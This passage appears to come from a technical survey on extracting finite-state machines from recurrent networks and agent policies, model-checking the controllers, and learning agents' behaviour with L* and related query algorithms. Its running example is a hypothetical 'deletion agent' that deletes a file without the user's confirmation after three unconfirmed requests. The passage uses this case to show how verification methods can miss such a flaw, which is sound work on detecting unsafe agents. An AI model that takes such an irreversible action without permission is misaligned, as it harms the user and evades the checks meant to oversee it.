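Merrill and Tsilivis propose a method that doesn't require choosing the number of states. It begins with a prefix tree, which has one node for each prefix of the sample strings. The string ab, for example, gives nodes for the empty string, a and ab, joined in that order. Each node records whether the network accepts its prefix and the network's state vector after reading it. The tree matches the network's outputs on the sample but accepts no other strings.

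The algorithm then merges two nodes if they pass two tests:

1. The network accepts both prefixes or rejects both.
2. The cosine of the angle between their state vectors is greater than 1 − κ, where κ is a small tolerance, usually 0.01.

The merged node keeps the transitions of both original nodes, which creates loops and lets the machine classify strings of any length. The merged node may have two transitions for the same symbol, which makes the machine nondeterministic. A standard construction turns the machine into a DFA, which the minimisation algorithm then reduces.

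The first test alone can't keep the machine consistent with the network's outputs on the sample, although Merrill and Tsilivis write that it does. Suppose the network rejects the empty string and a, but accepts aa. The nodes for the empty string and a pass the first test. If the algorithm merged them, the symbol a would lead from the merged node both to itself and to the accepting node for aa, so the machine would wrongly accept a. Only the second test can prevent this merge, and only if the network gives the two prefixes clearly different vectors.

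Merrill and Tsilivis's method worked well on the Tomita languages. They built each tree from 300 strings of ten symbols, compared the final DFA with the network on 1,000 strings of up to 50 symbols, and repeated this with five different samples. The DFA was correct all five times for languages 1 to 6 and three times for language 7. Average agreement on language 7 was 99.6%, while k-means was close to chance at 57%. A tolerance of 0.5 was much too loose for language 2 and produced a DFA that accepted only the empty string. A very strict tolerance produced a DFA with many duplicate states, which minimisation removed.

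### Training past convergence

Merrill and Tsilivis trained their networks for 22 epochs (passes through the training data), although the networks reached 100% accuracy within one or two. On language 6, extraction needed far fewer strings after 20 epochs than after 2, even though the network's accuracy was 100% both times. On languages 1 to 6, the number of states before minimisation also tended to fall during training, despite some sudden jumps.

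The probable reason is saturation. A simple recurrent network uses the tanh function to keep its state values between −1 and 1. As training makes the weights larger, the values move closer to these limits. If every value were exactly −1 or 1, the network would have a finite number of possible state vectors and would be a DFA. Merrill and Tsilivis confirmed that the weights grew, but they present the explanation as speculative.

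They also prove an upper bound on the tolerance κ. If each state vector, scaled to length 1, is within ε of its fully saturated version, two vectors that pass the similarity test belong to the same saturated state as long as √κ < √2·(1/√d − ε), where d is the number of units. With d = 100 and perfect saturation, this condition requires κ to be below 0.02. The proof covers the value they used, 0.01, if ε is below about 0.03.

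Mali and colleagues found the same benefit with clustering. They obtained stable DFAs from second-order networks in 8 cases out of 10, from LSTMs in 6 and from simple recurrent networks in 5. When they stopped training after five epochs of perfect validation accuracy, the figures for LSTMs and simple networks fell to 4 and 3. The second-order networks still yielded DFAs, but these had far more states, and minimising them did not always produce the correct DFA. Early stopping is common because it saves computation and limits overfitting, so networks in use may be harder to extract from than these experiments suggest.

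### Weighted automata

A DFA only accepts or rejects a string, but many networks output probabilities, which a weighted automaton can approximate. A weighted automaton has a row vector I for the initial state, a matrix E for each input symbol and a column vector F for the outputs. Its value for the string w1…wn is the product I·E(w1)·…·E(wn)·F. A DFA is a special case in which all the entries are 0 or 1.

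One way to obtain the matrices is to form clusters and count the transitions between them. Wei and colleagues did this with the output probabilities of two LSTMs, one that sorts news titles into seven topics and one that detects toxic comments. Entry (i, j) of a word's matrix is the share of cases in which that word took the network from cluster i to cluster j.

The difficulty is the size of the vocabulary. The news data contain about 20,000 words, and Wei and colleagues estimate that half of them occur at most twice. With 40 clusters, most rows of such a word's matrix have no data. When they filled the empty rows with zeros, the automaton's topic matched the LSTM's for 26% of test titles. Filling the rows with equal probabilities raised this to 60%, and using data from similar clusters raised it to 80%.

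They also gave the automaton a fixed probability of staying in its current state, to preserve some of the earlier context, and generated extra sentences by replacing words. Agreement then reached 84% for the news titles and 94% for the comments. The fixed probability made the chosen labels agree more often but made the label probabilities agree less closely. Clustering outputs also can't separate states that produce the same output. The deletion agent outputs "refuse" after the first, second and third unconfirmed request, so all three would fall into the same cluster and the count would be lost.

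Spectral methods replace clustering with linear algebra. They use the Hankel matrix, which has a row for every prefix u and a column for every suffix v. The entry in row u and column v is f(uv), the value the network gives to the whole string. If f is either accept or reject, two prefixes have identical rows exactly when they lead to the same state of the minimal DFA, so the number of distinct rows is the number of states in that DFA. The smallest weighted automaton can have fewer states, because its number of states equals the rank of the matrix, which is the size of the largest set of rows in which none is a weighted sum of the others.

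For example, let f(w) be the length of w, where w is a string of a's. The entry in the row for i a's and the column for j a's is i + j. All the rows are different, so no DFA-like machine with a finite number of states can compute f. But every row is a weighted sum of the first two, so the rank is 2, and a weighted automaton with two states computes f exactly, because the weight on a state can grow as the automaton counts.

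The extractor chooses a finite number of prefixes u and suffixes v and runs the network on every combination to fill a matrix H. A singular value decomposition then factorises H into P·S, where P has r columns and S has r rows. Keeping r small gives a small automaton that only approximates the network. The matrix for a symbol σ is P⁺·H_σ·S⁺, where H_σ contains the values f(uσv) and ⁺ denotes the pseudo-inverse, which generalises the inverse to matrices that don't have one. Merrill and Tsilivis cite 2021 work by Lacroce and colleagues that applies spectral learning to recurrent networks. The method needs only the network's outputs, so it is automata learning by the distinction made earlier. Its r states are coordinates that may have negative weights, which makes them harder to interpret than the states of a DFA.

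### Whether activations cluster by state

All clustering methods assume that a network gives similar vectors to histories that lead to the same behavioural state. Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues (2023), in *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth*, tested this assumption on 59 regular languages, most of them random, with minimal automata of up to 12 states. They trained simple recurrent networks, LSTMs and GRUs and kept the 1,350 with at least 80% accuracy. They ran each network alongside the correct automaton on about 2,000 strings and labelled each state vector with the automaton's state at that point.

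Muškardin and colleagues first tested whether flat boundaries can separate the vectors of different automaton states. Logistic regression, given the correct states as labels, separated them without error for 91% of the networks. Michalenko and colleagues had less success and often could not predict the DFA state from the vector. One possible reason for the difference is that Muškardin and colleagues trained their networks until validation accuracy had been perfect for three epochs in a row.

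An extractor, however, has to find the clusters without knowing the correct states. To measure how well this works, Muškardin and colleagues calculate the "ambiguity" of each cluster, which is 0 if all its vectors belong to one automaton state and 1 if they are spread evenly over all the states. With eight times as many clusters as automaton states, k-means had zero ambiguity for 58% of the networks. The average was 0.018, but the worst case was 0.67. Another algorithm, mean shift, had zero ambiguity for almost 99% of the networks, partly because it formed up to 1,500 clusters from about 2,500 vectors. Clusters of one or two vectors are unlikely to mix states, but they also do little to abstract from the individual vectors.

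Clusters were clearest in GRUs and least clear in simple networks with ReLU units, whose values have no upper limit. In the training runs that Muškardin and colleagues followed, ambiguity fell as accuracy rose. They conclude that safety-critical applications cannot rely on clustering alone.

The deletion agent shows why a low average ambiguity is not enough. With four clusters, only the one containing (no, 2) and (no, 3) is ambiguous. It covers a tenth of the record, and the average ambiguity, weighted by cluster size, is only about 0.046, but the flaw is hidden in that cluster. An average over typical inputs gives little weight to rare states, and unwanted behaviour may well be rare.

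### Kolen's objection

John Kolen questioned the whole approach in 1994, in a paper called *Fool's Gold*. His argument, as Wang and colleagues and Muškardin and colleagues describe it, can be set out in four steps:

1. A recurrent network is a deterministic system whose state is a point in a continuous space.
2. The extractor divides this space into regions and then keeps only the region, which loses information about where in the region the point was.
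3. The network may drive nearby points apart, in some cases exponentially fast.
4. Two histories that end in the same region can therefore end in different regions after the same further inputs.

The extracted machine then has a nondeterministic transition that does not exist in the network. The machine's states depend on where the observer drew the boundaries, so they may reflect the partition more than the network.

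This can happen under a simple rule that a few ReLU units can compute. Let the state be a number x between 0 and 1. At each step, the system replaces x with 2x if x is at most 1/2, and with 2(1 − x) otherwise. The distance between two nearby points doubles at every step until they are on different sides of 1/2. If an observer divides the range into halves, the next half seems random. Smaller regions don't help, because with 4, 8 or 1,024 equal intervals, each interval still spreads over two intervals in one step.

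How serious this is depends on what the network outputs. If the network outputs at every step whether x is above 1/2, any two different starting values eventually produce different outputs. The system then has infinitely many behavioural states, so no method can produce an exact finite machine. If the output doesn't depend on x, the apparent randomness is harmless and minimisation removes it. The network that imitates the deletion agent has four behavioural states. Two clusters give a misleading machine but five give a correct one, so in this case the objection applies to the partition rather than to extraction itself.

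### Replies to Kolen

One answer is that some networks pull nearby points together. In 1996 Omlin and Giles proved that second-order networks with sigmoid units can simulate a DFA stably if their weights are large enough. Mali and colleagues give a version of the central step. If a unit should be at 0 or 1 and is off by less than 1/2, a steep sigmoid centred on 1/2 moves it closer to the correct value. With a steepness of 20, a unit that should be at 1 but is at 0.7 moves to 0.98, and a second application takes it above 0.999. Errors therefore shrink, and all the vectors near a corner of the space stay together. The proof shows only that such networks exist, but the experiments on longer training suggest that many trained networks move in that direction.

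Wang and colleagues tried ten random initial vectors for each language and found that, with a large enough k, the choice of vector made almost no difference to the extracted machines. They offer this as evidence against Kolen. But they chose each vector before training, so the experiment shows only that networks trained from different initial vectors are equally easy to extract machines from. Kolen is concerned with what happens inside a trained network when two of its state vectors differ slightly. A direct test would disturb a trained network's state vector and measure whether the difference grows.

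All of these experiments use older types of recurrent cell, and the stability argument doesn't carry over directly to state-space models. If two copies of a state-space layer receive the same inputs, the input terms cancel in the difference between their states, and that difference is multiplied by the same matrices as the states themselves. Nothing pushes the states towards separate corners, and the layer can shrink small differences only by shrinking large ones at the same rate, which also makes it lose information about earlier inputs. A layer that tracks parity by changing the sign of a number keeps a small error at the same size indefinitely. The nonlinear parts between layers might still correct such errors, but the proofs about sigmoid networks don't show that they do.

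The extractor can also start with a provisional partition and refine it. If it finds two histories in the same region that lead to different later behaviour, it can split the region, as Weiss and colleagues do when a query reveals such a conflict. This corrects the errors the extractor finds, but the splitting may never end if the network has infinitely many behavioural states.

The most direct solution is to change the network. In 1993, before Kolen's paper, Zeng, Goodman and Smyth noticed that the clusters of second-order networks became unstable on longer strings. They made the network round its state to one of a finite number of values at each step, and adapted the training rule accordingly. All the histories in a region then have exactly the same state vector, so there are no small differences to grow, and the regions are part of the network rather than imposed by the observer. The drawback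 is that the network has to learn its task with a rounded state, as do the quantised control policies that researchers later trained for the same reason.

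## Extracting finite controllers from policies and checking them

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. When a recurrent network serves as an agent's policy, each action changes the environment and therefore the network's next input. A finite-state machine that imitates the network almost perfectly can still end up in very different situations after one action that differs from the network's. But if we know the environment's rules, we can combine them with the machine and calculate how often it reaches a bad outcome.

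### Quantised bottlenecks

Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, extracted machines from networks that play Atari video games. Such a network turns each screen into a feature vector f, uses f to update its hidden state h, and chooses an action based on h. Koul and colleagues could not get good Atari scores by training networks with discrete memory from scratch, so they took ordinary trained networks and made them discrete afterwards:

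1. They run the trained network and record its vectors f and h.
2. They train two autoencoders, one for f and one for h. An autoencoder compresses its input into a short code and reconstructs the input from the code. Here, each entry of the code is rounded to −1, 0 or 1, so a code with B entries has 3^B possible values.
3. They insert the autoencoders into the network, so that f and h pass through the codes at every step. The reconstruction is imperfect, so they may then fine-tune the network to match the original's action probabilities.
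4. They run the modified network and list the codes that occur. Each memory code becomes a state and each feature code an input symbol, and the recorded transitions fill in the table. The result is a Moore machine whose outputs are actions.
5. They minimise the machine, merging both states and input symbols.

Rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, which would stop the encoder from learning, so training computes gradients as if rounding left its input unchanged. The values before rounding come from the function 1.5·tanh(x) + 0.5·tanh(−3x). Its slope is zero at x = 0, which makes it easier for the encoder to produce the code value 0 than with an ordinary tanh.

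The length of the code affects the result. On the fifth Tomita language, a 16-entry code gave the correct four states after minimisation, but an 8-entry code gave 115 states and 96% accuracy. The Atari ranges below come from the four combinations of code lengths that Koul and colleagues tried on each game.

| Game | Original network's score | States before minimisation | States after | Machine's score |
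|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 373–383 | 3–4 | 21 |
| Freeway | 21 | 1 | 1 | 21 |
| Bowling | 60 | 26–49 | 24–33 | 60 |
| Boxing | 100 | 1,173–2,621 | 13–14 | 97–100 |
| Breakout | 773 | 1,583–1,898 | 8–11 | 377–423 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,495–1,931 | 6–12 | 1,040–1,430 |

The losses on the last two games came from rare situations that the autoencoders reconstructed badly. In Breakout, the player has to press the fire button after clearing the first board, but the quantised network doesn't, and the game times out. Clustering activations has the same weakness with rare states.

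### What minimisation can hide

In the minimised Pong machine, the input symbol alone determines the next state, so Koul and colleagues conclude that the Pong policy needs no memory. The Bowling and Freeway machines have only one input symbol, so these policies are "open-loop", which means they play a fixed sequence of actions regardless of the screen.

Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2021), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, applied the method to seven Atari games and three control tasks and found the minimised machines hard to interpret. Game screens that look unrelated to a person often led to the same state. They also counted decision points, the states from which the next state depends on the observation. These are some of their results for the shorter codes:

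| Task | States before → after minimisation | Decision points before → after | Score before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 383 → 3 | 0 → 3 | 21 → 21 |
| Boxing | 1,274 → 19 | 0 → 19 | 100 → 100 |
| Space Invaders | 1,700 → 30 | 102 → 30 | 1,820 → 1,820 |
| CartPole | 7 → 3 | 6 → 2 | 500 → 500 |
| Acrobot | 12 → 3 | 9 → 3 | −77.1 → −80 |
| Lunar Lander | 1,426 → 41 | 195 → 41 | 180.4 → 165 |

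The Boxing machine had no decision points before minimisation, so its recorded runs never depended on the screen. After minimisation, every state was a decision point, and a reader would conclude that the policy reacts to its opponent. This probably happened because the transition table is almost empty. With 1,274 states and 1,270 input symbols, it has about 1.6 million entries, and the recorded runs probably filled a few thousand at most. The minimisation method that both papers cite is designed for incomplete tables. It can merge two states with the same action as long as their recorded entries don't conflict, and the machine then has to use the input symbols to make distinctions that the separate states made before.

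Empty entries may also explain why the score on Lunar Lander fell from 204.9 to 147 with a longer code. A fully equivalent machine would keep its score, apart from chance. However, the control tasks have random elements, so a new run can reach combinations of state and observation that never occurred in the recorded runs.

Danesh and colleagues therefore start from the unminimised machine. They draw each sequence of states without a decision as a single arrow to make the decisions visible. They then remove branches one at a time, starting with the least used, and undo any removal that lowers the score by more than a tolerance. One Pong machine had a single decision point after the first step. The branch taken there depended on a tiny difference in the ball's position between odd and even rounds, and removing the extra branches didn't lower the score. Pruning removed every decision point in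 all seven Atari games but left 184 of 195 in Lunar Lander.

Pong can thus be played by a policy without memory or by one that uses only memory. Both policies can score 21 because these versions of the games are deterministic, so either the screen or the elapsed time is enough to choose the next action. Pruning shows what the task requires, but a pruned machine no longer represents the network faithfully, because the network did take the branches that were removed. In Atari games with random elements, Danesh and colleagues found that different episodes shared few states and that the machines were hard to analyse.

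### Combining a controller with its environment

A Markov decision process describes an environment by its states, the available actions, a reward function and the probabilities T(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) adds a function O that gives the observation z = O(s) in each state. The agent sees only z, and several states can share an observation, so the agent may need memory to act well.

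A finite-state controller supplies this memory as a finite set of nodes. In node n, on observation z, it takes action a with probability δ(a | n, z) and moves to node n′ with probability η(n′ | n, z). Once the controller is fixed, no choices remain open, and controller and environment together form a Markov chain whose states are pairs (s, n). Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give its transition probabilities as:

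T(s′, n′ | s, n) = η(n′ | n, z) · Σ_a δ(a | n, z) · T(s′ | s, a), where z = O(s)

A system of linear equations with one unknown per pair then gives the probability of eventually reaching a bad state, or the expected total reward. Model checkers such as PRISM and Storm build the chain and solve the equations, so the result covers every possible run and has no sampling error.

The deletion agent can serve as a controller. Suppose its user wants a file deleted and, after each refusal, confirms or asks again with equal probability. A user who has confirmed then repeats the request. The environment has two states in which the user asks, one before confirming and one after. The agent receives d in both, so it can tell them apart only by remembering whether the user has confirmed.

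Let x0 be the probability that the deletion is unconfirmed if the agent is in q0 and the user asks without having confirmed, and define x1, x2 and x3 similarly for q1, q2 and q3. In q0, q1 and q2 the agent refuses, and half the time the user then confirms, which makes the deletion legitimate, so x0 = x1/2, x1 = x2/2 and x2 = x3/2. In q3 the agent deletes at once, so x3 = 1 and x0 = 1/8. The same calculation with the designer's two-state machine as the controller gives 0, which is wrong for the real agent.

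### A loop of extraction, checking and retraining

Carr, Jansen and Topcu (2020), in *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints*, use the result of the check to improve the policy. The user specifies a requirement, for example that the agent reaches a target with probability at least 0.9. Their iterative method extracts a controller using a quantised bottleneck for the memory, combines it with the POMDP and checks the requirement with the model checker PRISM. If the requirement fails, PRISM's results are used to identify critical pairs of environment state and memory node.

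The next step depends on how random the controller's actions are at these pairs. Carr and colleagues measure this by entropy, which is 0 if the controller always takes the same action and 1 if all actions are equally likely. High average entropy suggests the network has had too little training in such situations, so they retrain it. Low entropy suggests the controller needs more memory, so they lengthen the code. (One paragraph of the paper swaps these two cases.) In their worked example, a controller with one memory node reaches the target with probability 1/3. It always takes the same action, so the entropy is 0 and the loop adds a second node. The controller then meets the requirement.

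Retraining uses a policy that sees the full state of the environment. This policy acts from the critical states, and the network learns to imitate its recorded actions from the observations alone. A weakness is that the network can't learn to explore this way, because a policy with full information never has to find out where it is.

Carr and colleagues tested the loop on navigation problems, stopping after ten rounds of retraining. In an environment with 160,000 states, its controller reached the target without a collision with probability 0.98. The loop's controllers were much better than those from the earlier method in *Counterexample-Guided Strategy Improvement for POMDPs Using Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019), which used hand-designed memory. In the largest grid, the expected cost was 35 instead of 531. Carr and colleagues claim results within 2% of the optimum, but their table shows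 costs about 10% higher than a conventional solver's on one maze and 9% higher on one grid.

### Larger problems and hidden models

Lexpop, by Hudák and colleagues, trains the network by reinforcement learning in a fast simulator, without using a policy that sees the full state. It then extracts a controller from recorded observations and actions, using one of two methods. Alergia merges states with similar recorded futures. SIG trains a second network whose memory can hold only one of N nodes, where the user chooses N. SIG then builds the controller by querying this network on every combination of node and observation, so the controller's table has no empty entries.

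Hudák and colleagues report the performance of both the original network and the controllers, so readers can see how much is lost by replacing the network. They estimated the network's value from at least 512 simulated episodes and calculated the controllers' values with Storm. Higher values are better, and the last column gives the result of SAYNT, a solver that works directly on the POMDP.

| Problem | Network (simulated) | Alergia controller | SIG controller | SAYNT |
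|---|---|---|---|---|
| maze-10 | 8.86 | 8.52 | 8.54 | 8.59 |
| rocks-16 | −48.17 | −51.49 | −48.70 | −36.91 |
| network-3-8-20 | −7.36 | −8.07 | −7.70 | −10.45 |
| network-5-10-8 | −12.56 | −13.76 | −12.71 | −16.12 |
| intercept-16 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| evade-n17 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| drone-2-8-1 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.40 |

The SIG controllers had only three memory nodes each and lost between 1% and 5% of the network's value. The Alergia controllers lost up to about 10%. On the five largest problems, the controllers were still clearly better than SAYNT's.

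In a hidden-model POMDP, the agent faces one of a finite set of environments and doesn't know which. The environments share their states, actions and observations but differ in their transition probabilities and rewards. A controller's robust value is its value in the environment where it does worst. Lexpop extracts a controller, uses a tool called PAYNT to find that environment, adds it to the training set and repeats. Adding randomly chosen environments instead made training unstable.

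Hudák and colleagues compared Lexpop with RFPG, a 2025 method by Galesloot and colleagues that improves a controller directly by following gradients computed over the whole state space. RFPG was better on the two smallest problems. On the largest, with 400 environments and 262,000 states, the average robust value was −87 for SIG and −2,114 for RFPG, but RFPG was so slow that Hudák and colleagues had to limit it to one memory node. They also mention pessimistic iterative planning, another 2025 method by Galesloot and colleagues, which handles infinite sets of environments but trains its networks on approximations computed from the model.

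Extraction loses more performance when the model is hidden, because the memory has to track both the state and which environment is likely. On one problem, the performance gap between the network and the controller grew as the network improved. When Hudák and colleagues let the second network use memory that wasn't discrete, it performed as well as the original, so the limited memory caused the gap.

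### Deploying the controller or keeping the network

If the developer deploys the checked controller, the calculated value applies to the deployed policy, provided that the model of the environment is correct. The loss in performance is small in most of the single-environment problems above, but in Breakout it is about half the score. If the developer keeps the network, performance doesn't drop, but the value was calculated for a different policy, and a separate argument is needed to show that it holds for the network. Similar scores are not enough, since two policies can fail equally often in different situations. Carr and colleagues don't report the value of the original network, so the performance lost by replacing it can't be determined from their results.

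Koul and colleagues' quantised network is a compromise that keeps the original network's image processing and has memory that is discrete by construction. But the extracted table covers only the transitions in the recorded runs, and it doesn't show which input symbol each possible screen produces.

### Language models without memory

A policy without memory doesn't need extraction, because its action depends only on the current state of the environment. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) uses this to check language models directly. Starting from the initial state, its tool describes each state to the language model in a prompt, gets an action back and adds every state that this action can lead to, until no new states are left. This produces a Markov chain of the language model acting in the environment, which the model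 checker Storm then verifies.

The tests covered five small open models with up to 7 billion parameters, so the scores are weak evidence about larger ones. In Frozen Lake, the agent crosses a slippery 4 × 4 grid with holes in the ice. Four of the models fell into the water with probability 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.18 for a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The fifth, Mistral, never fell in, but its chain has only four states, too few to include a path to the goal, which is six moves from the start. The four states and ten transitions match a policy that always answers "up", which makes the agent slide back and forth along the top edge. A safety check should therefore also test whether the agent can reach its goal.

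The result is exact for one combination of model, prompt, random seed, environment and parser (the program that turns the model's answer into an action). When the parser finds no valid action, it can substitute a default one, which becomes part of the policy being checked. The method doesn't cover randomly sampled answers or any dependence on earlier steps. For example, if the deletion agent's prompt contained only the latest message, the agent couldn't count its refusals and the flaw could not appear. Including the conversation in the state would allow the flaw to appear, but the tool would then have to query the model for every possible conversation.

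In *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025), the same three researchers check the text a model generates, including the randomness of sampling. Their tool, LLMChecker, starts from a given text and treats every continuation as a separate state. At each step it keeps the most likely next tokens until their total probability reaches a threshold α or there are k of them. All other tokens lead to a single end state, and the tool stops at a fixed depth, between 2 and 10 tokens in the experiments. It labels each text with a score, such as the number of gendered words, and Storm calculates the probability of reaching a given score.

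For the opening "The player won because", with five more tokens, α = 0.8 and k = 15, Mistral-7B produced about 260,000 states. The probability of male-leaning text was 0.0365, compared with 0.0030 for female-leaning text. If the tool keeps exactly 80% of the probability at each step, these figures cover only 0.8^5, or about 33%, of the total probability after five steps, and less if k cuts the list off earlier. As long as the end state doesn't count as gendered, 0.0365 is a lower bound, and a result of 0 means only that the tool kept no such text.

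## Learning a machine by asking queries

Most methods of active automata learning, in which the learner chooses the inputs, go back to L*, which Dana Angluin published in 1987. In L*, the learner puts two kinds of question to a teacher who knows the system:

- A membership query asks what the system does with one input sequence. For a DFA the answer is accept or reject, and for a Mealy machine it is the sequence of outputs.
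- An equivalence query asks whether the learner's current machine, called the hypothesis, matches the system on every input sequence. If it doesn't, the teacher returns a counterexample, a sequence on which the two differ.

Running the agent answers a membership query. Equivalence queries are harder because usually nobody knows the right machine, so in practice the learner runs tests to look for a counterexample. *Error-awareness Accelerates Active Automata Learning* (Kruger, Junges and Rot, 2026) points out that these tests make up most of the interactions with the system.

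### The observation table

L* stores the answers to its queries in a table. Each row is labelled with a prefix, an input sequence that leads to some state, and each column with a suffix, an input sequence to try from that state. In the version for Mealy machines, the cell in row u and column w can hold the system's last output when it receives u followed by w. Prefixes with different rows lead to different behavioural states. If two prefixes have equal rows, they may lead to the same state, or the table may not yet include a suffix that distinguishes them.

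The prefixes form a set S, which starts with only the empty sequence ε. The table also has a row for every one-step extension, meaning a member of S followed by one more input. The columns start with the single inputs, so that the table contains the output of every transition. Before L* can build a hypothesis, the table must have two properties:

- It must be closed: the row of every one-step extension equals the row of some prefix in S. If one doesn't, a transition leads to a state that the machine lacks, and L* adds that extension to S.
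- It must be consistent: if two prefixes in S have equal rows, their rows are still equal after the same further input. If they aren't, the two prefixes lead to different states. L* then adds a column for that input followed by the suffix on which the extensions differ.

The hypothesis has one state for each different row in S. From the state for prefix u, input a leads to the state whose row equals that of ua, and the output is the entry in column a of u's row.

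### L* on the deletion agent

On the deletion agent, L* starts with the columns c and d. The rows of ε and d are both (ack, refuse). The row of c is (ack, run), which matches no row in S, so L* adds c to S and fills in rows for cc and cd. The row of cc equals the row of c, and the row of cd equals the row of ε. The table is then closed with two states, and its hypothesis is the designer's machine, which never deletes without permission.

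Suppose the equivalence query returns dddd. The hypothesis outputs refuse four times, but the agent's fourth output is run. Angluin's original rule adds every prefix of the counterexample to S, which makes the table inconsistent. The prefixes ε, d and dd all have the row (ack, refuse), but appending d to dd gives ddd, whose row is (ack, run). L* therefore adds the column dd, which separates dd from ε and d. The rows of ε and d are still equal, but their extensions d and dd now differ in the new column, so L* also adds the column ddd.

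| Prefix | c | d | dd | ddd | Behavioural state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε | ack | refuse | refuse | refuse | q0 |
| d | ack | refuse | refuse | run | q1 |
| dd | ack | refuse | run | refuse | q2 |
| c | ack | run | refuse | refuse | q3 |

All other prefixes in the table repeat one of these four rows, and the new hypothesis matches the agent exactly. A later rule, which Shahbaz and Groz proposed for Mealy machines in 2009, reaches the same result with a final table of 36 cells instead of 52. It removes the longest prefix of the counterexample that already has a row, here d, and adds the suffixes of the remaining ddd as columns.

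The learner could not have found the flaw without the counterexample, because the two-state table was closed and consistent, and every answer in it was correct.

### How many queries L* needs

Every counterexample forces at least one new state, so a system with n behavioural states takes at most n equivalence queries. If no counterexample is longer than m, S grows to at most about nm prefixes, each with one extension per input symbol. Repairs add fewer than n columns. The product is on the order of |Σ|·n²·m membership queries, the bound given in *Can LLM Agents Infer World Models?* by Menaged, Lior and colleagues (2026). The Mealy form also has its initial columns, which affect the bound if there are more input symbols than states.

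A newer algorithm, TTT, needs on the order of |Σ|·n² + n·log m queries. The logarithm comes from a binary search that Ronald Rivest and Robert Schapire introduced. The search replaces the beginning of the counterexample with the prefix that the hypothesis treats as equivalent, and looks for the point where the system's output changes. In the two-state hypothesis, d leads to the same state as ε. Replacing the first d of dddd with ε leaves ddd, and the agent's last output changes from run to refuse. So the suffix ddd separates d from ε, and the learner can add this one suffix instead of every prefix of the counterexample.

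### The Kearns–Vazirani tree

L* fills in every column for every row, although one or two suffixes are often enough to recognise a state. In their 1994 textbook, Michael Kearns and Umesh Vazirani described a method that needs fewer queries because it arranges the suffixes in a tree. Each inner node holds a suffix and has a branch for each answer, and each leaf is a state. To find out where a sequence u leads, the learner runs u followed by the suffix at the root, takes the branch for the answer, and repeats this at each node until it reaches a leaf.

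For the deletion agent, the finished tree tests d first, and run means the state is q3. If the agent refuses, the tree tests dd, where run means q2. If it refuses again, the tree tests ddd, where run means q1 and refuse means q0. The learner needs one test to place cc and three to place cd. Placing all five one-step extensions that aren't already known takes seven tests, whereas the table has 20 cells for them.

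Each counterexample adds one leaf to the tree, giving the learner a complete machine with one more state. The learner can stop when it reaches a limit on size or resource use. L* has no valid hypothesis while it repairs its table, and a repair can add several states at once, as it did after the counterexample dddd.

If learning stops early, the resulting machine can miss the agent's flaw. On the deletion agent, the first use of dddd adds a leaf for dd, but the tree doesn't yet separate d from ε, so no transition leads to the new state. The three-state machine therefore behaves exactly like the designer's. The flaw appears only after dddd is used again, which adds q1.

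### Finite inputs

L* tries every input in every state, so the alphabet has to be finite and preferably small. For an agent that accepts free text, someone has to write a layer that turns c into a message such as "Yes, you may delete it" and sorts the agent's replies into ack, refuse and run. The learned machine describes how the agent responds to those messages. If the agent complies with polite requests but not blunt ones, a layer that uses both for d will make the agent look random. Giving each phrasing its own symbol solves this but increases the number of queries.

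Kruger and colleagues reduce the number of interactions needed to learn systems in which most inputs cause errors. They assume that an error is permanent, as when a server has closed the connection, so a query can stop at the first one. They adapt L#, a recent algorithm that keeps all observed runs in a tree and treats two nodes as different states once the same inputs have produced different outputs from them. Their versions can also use a reference DFA that describes which sequences should avoid errors. In a small example based on the TLS internet protocol, seven tests contain 18 inputs. Stopping at errors leaves 11, and a correct and complete reference leaves a single test with two inputs. On larger systems, limited knowledge of errors reduced the interactions by about one order of magnitude, and strong knowledge reduced them by several.

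However, the assumption has to be right. A refusal looks like an error, but if the learner treated the deletion agent's refusals as permanent, it would end every query at the first refusal and never send four ds in a row.

### A reliable reset

Every membership query must start from the same initial state. Suppose the deletion agent keeps its refusal count in a notes file that persists between conversations. The learner sends dd and gets two refusals. When it sends dd again in a new conversation, the count is already 2, so the agent refuses once and then deletes. The learner now has two different answers for dd.

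One remedy is to run the agent in a container and restore a saved copy of its memory and files before each query. This takes time, and it doesn't undo effects outside the container, such as an email that the agent has sent. Simulating email and other services avoids such lasting effects, but the learned machine then describes how the agent behaves in the simulation.

Some systems have an input sequence that works as a reset. The deletion agent goes to q3 on c from any state and then to q0 on d, so cd always returns it to the start, but each reset causes one deletion. Rivest and Schapire showed in 1989 how to learn without a reset by using homing sequences, whose outputs identify the state the system has reached. Their method requires every state to be reachable from every other, so it can't be used on agents that can do something irreversible.

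### Repeatable answers

L* treats each answer as final. A single wrong cell can make a row look new, and the learner then adds a state that doesn't exist and uses queries to explore it. An agent's answers can vary because the language model samples its output, because a search tool returns different pages from one day to the next, or because the provider may update the model during learning, so that the table mixes answers from two systems.

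Replaying recorded tool results keeps the tools constant, but only for calls the agent has made before, and new queries can lead to new calls. Fixing the random seed, or always taking the most likely token, removes the randomness from sampling, but the machine then describes the agent only under that setting. If an agent deletes without permission in 20% of conversations, it will refuse under most seeds. Hosted models may still vary slightly with the same seed, because parallel hardware doesn't always add numbers in the same order.

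Another remedy is to repeat each query and take the majority answer. If each answer is independently correct with probability 0.8, then by Hoeffding's inequality 39 repetitions reduce the chance of a wrong majority to below 0.001. The 36 cells of the deletion agent's table correspond to 28 different input sequences, so this would take 1,092 runs. Voting makes sense if the errors come from the measurement, such as a classifier that sometimes mislabels the agent's reply. If the agent itself is random, voting removes real behaviour, and the agent that deletes without permission 20% of the time would appear in the learned machine as one that always refuses.

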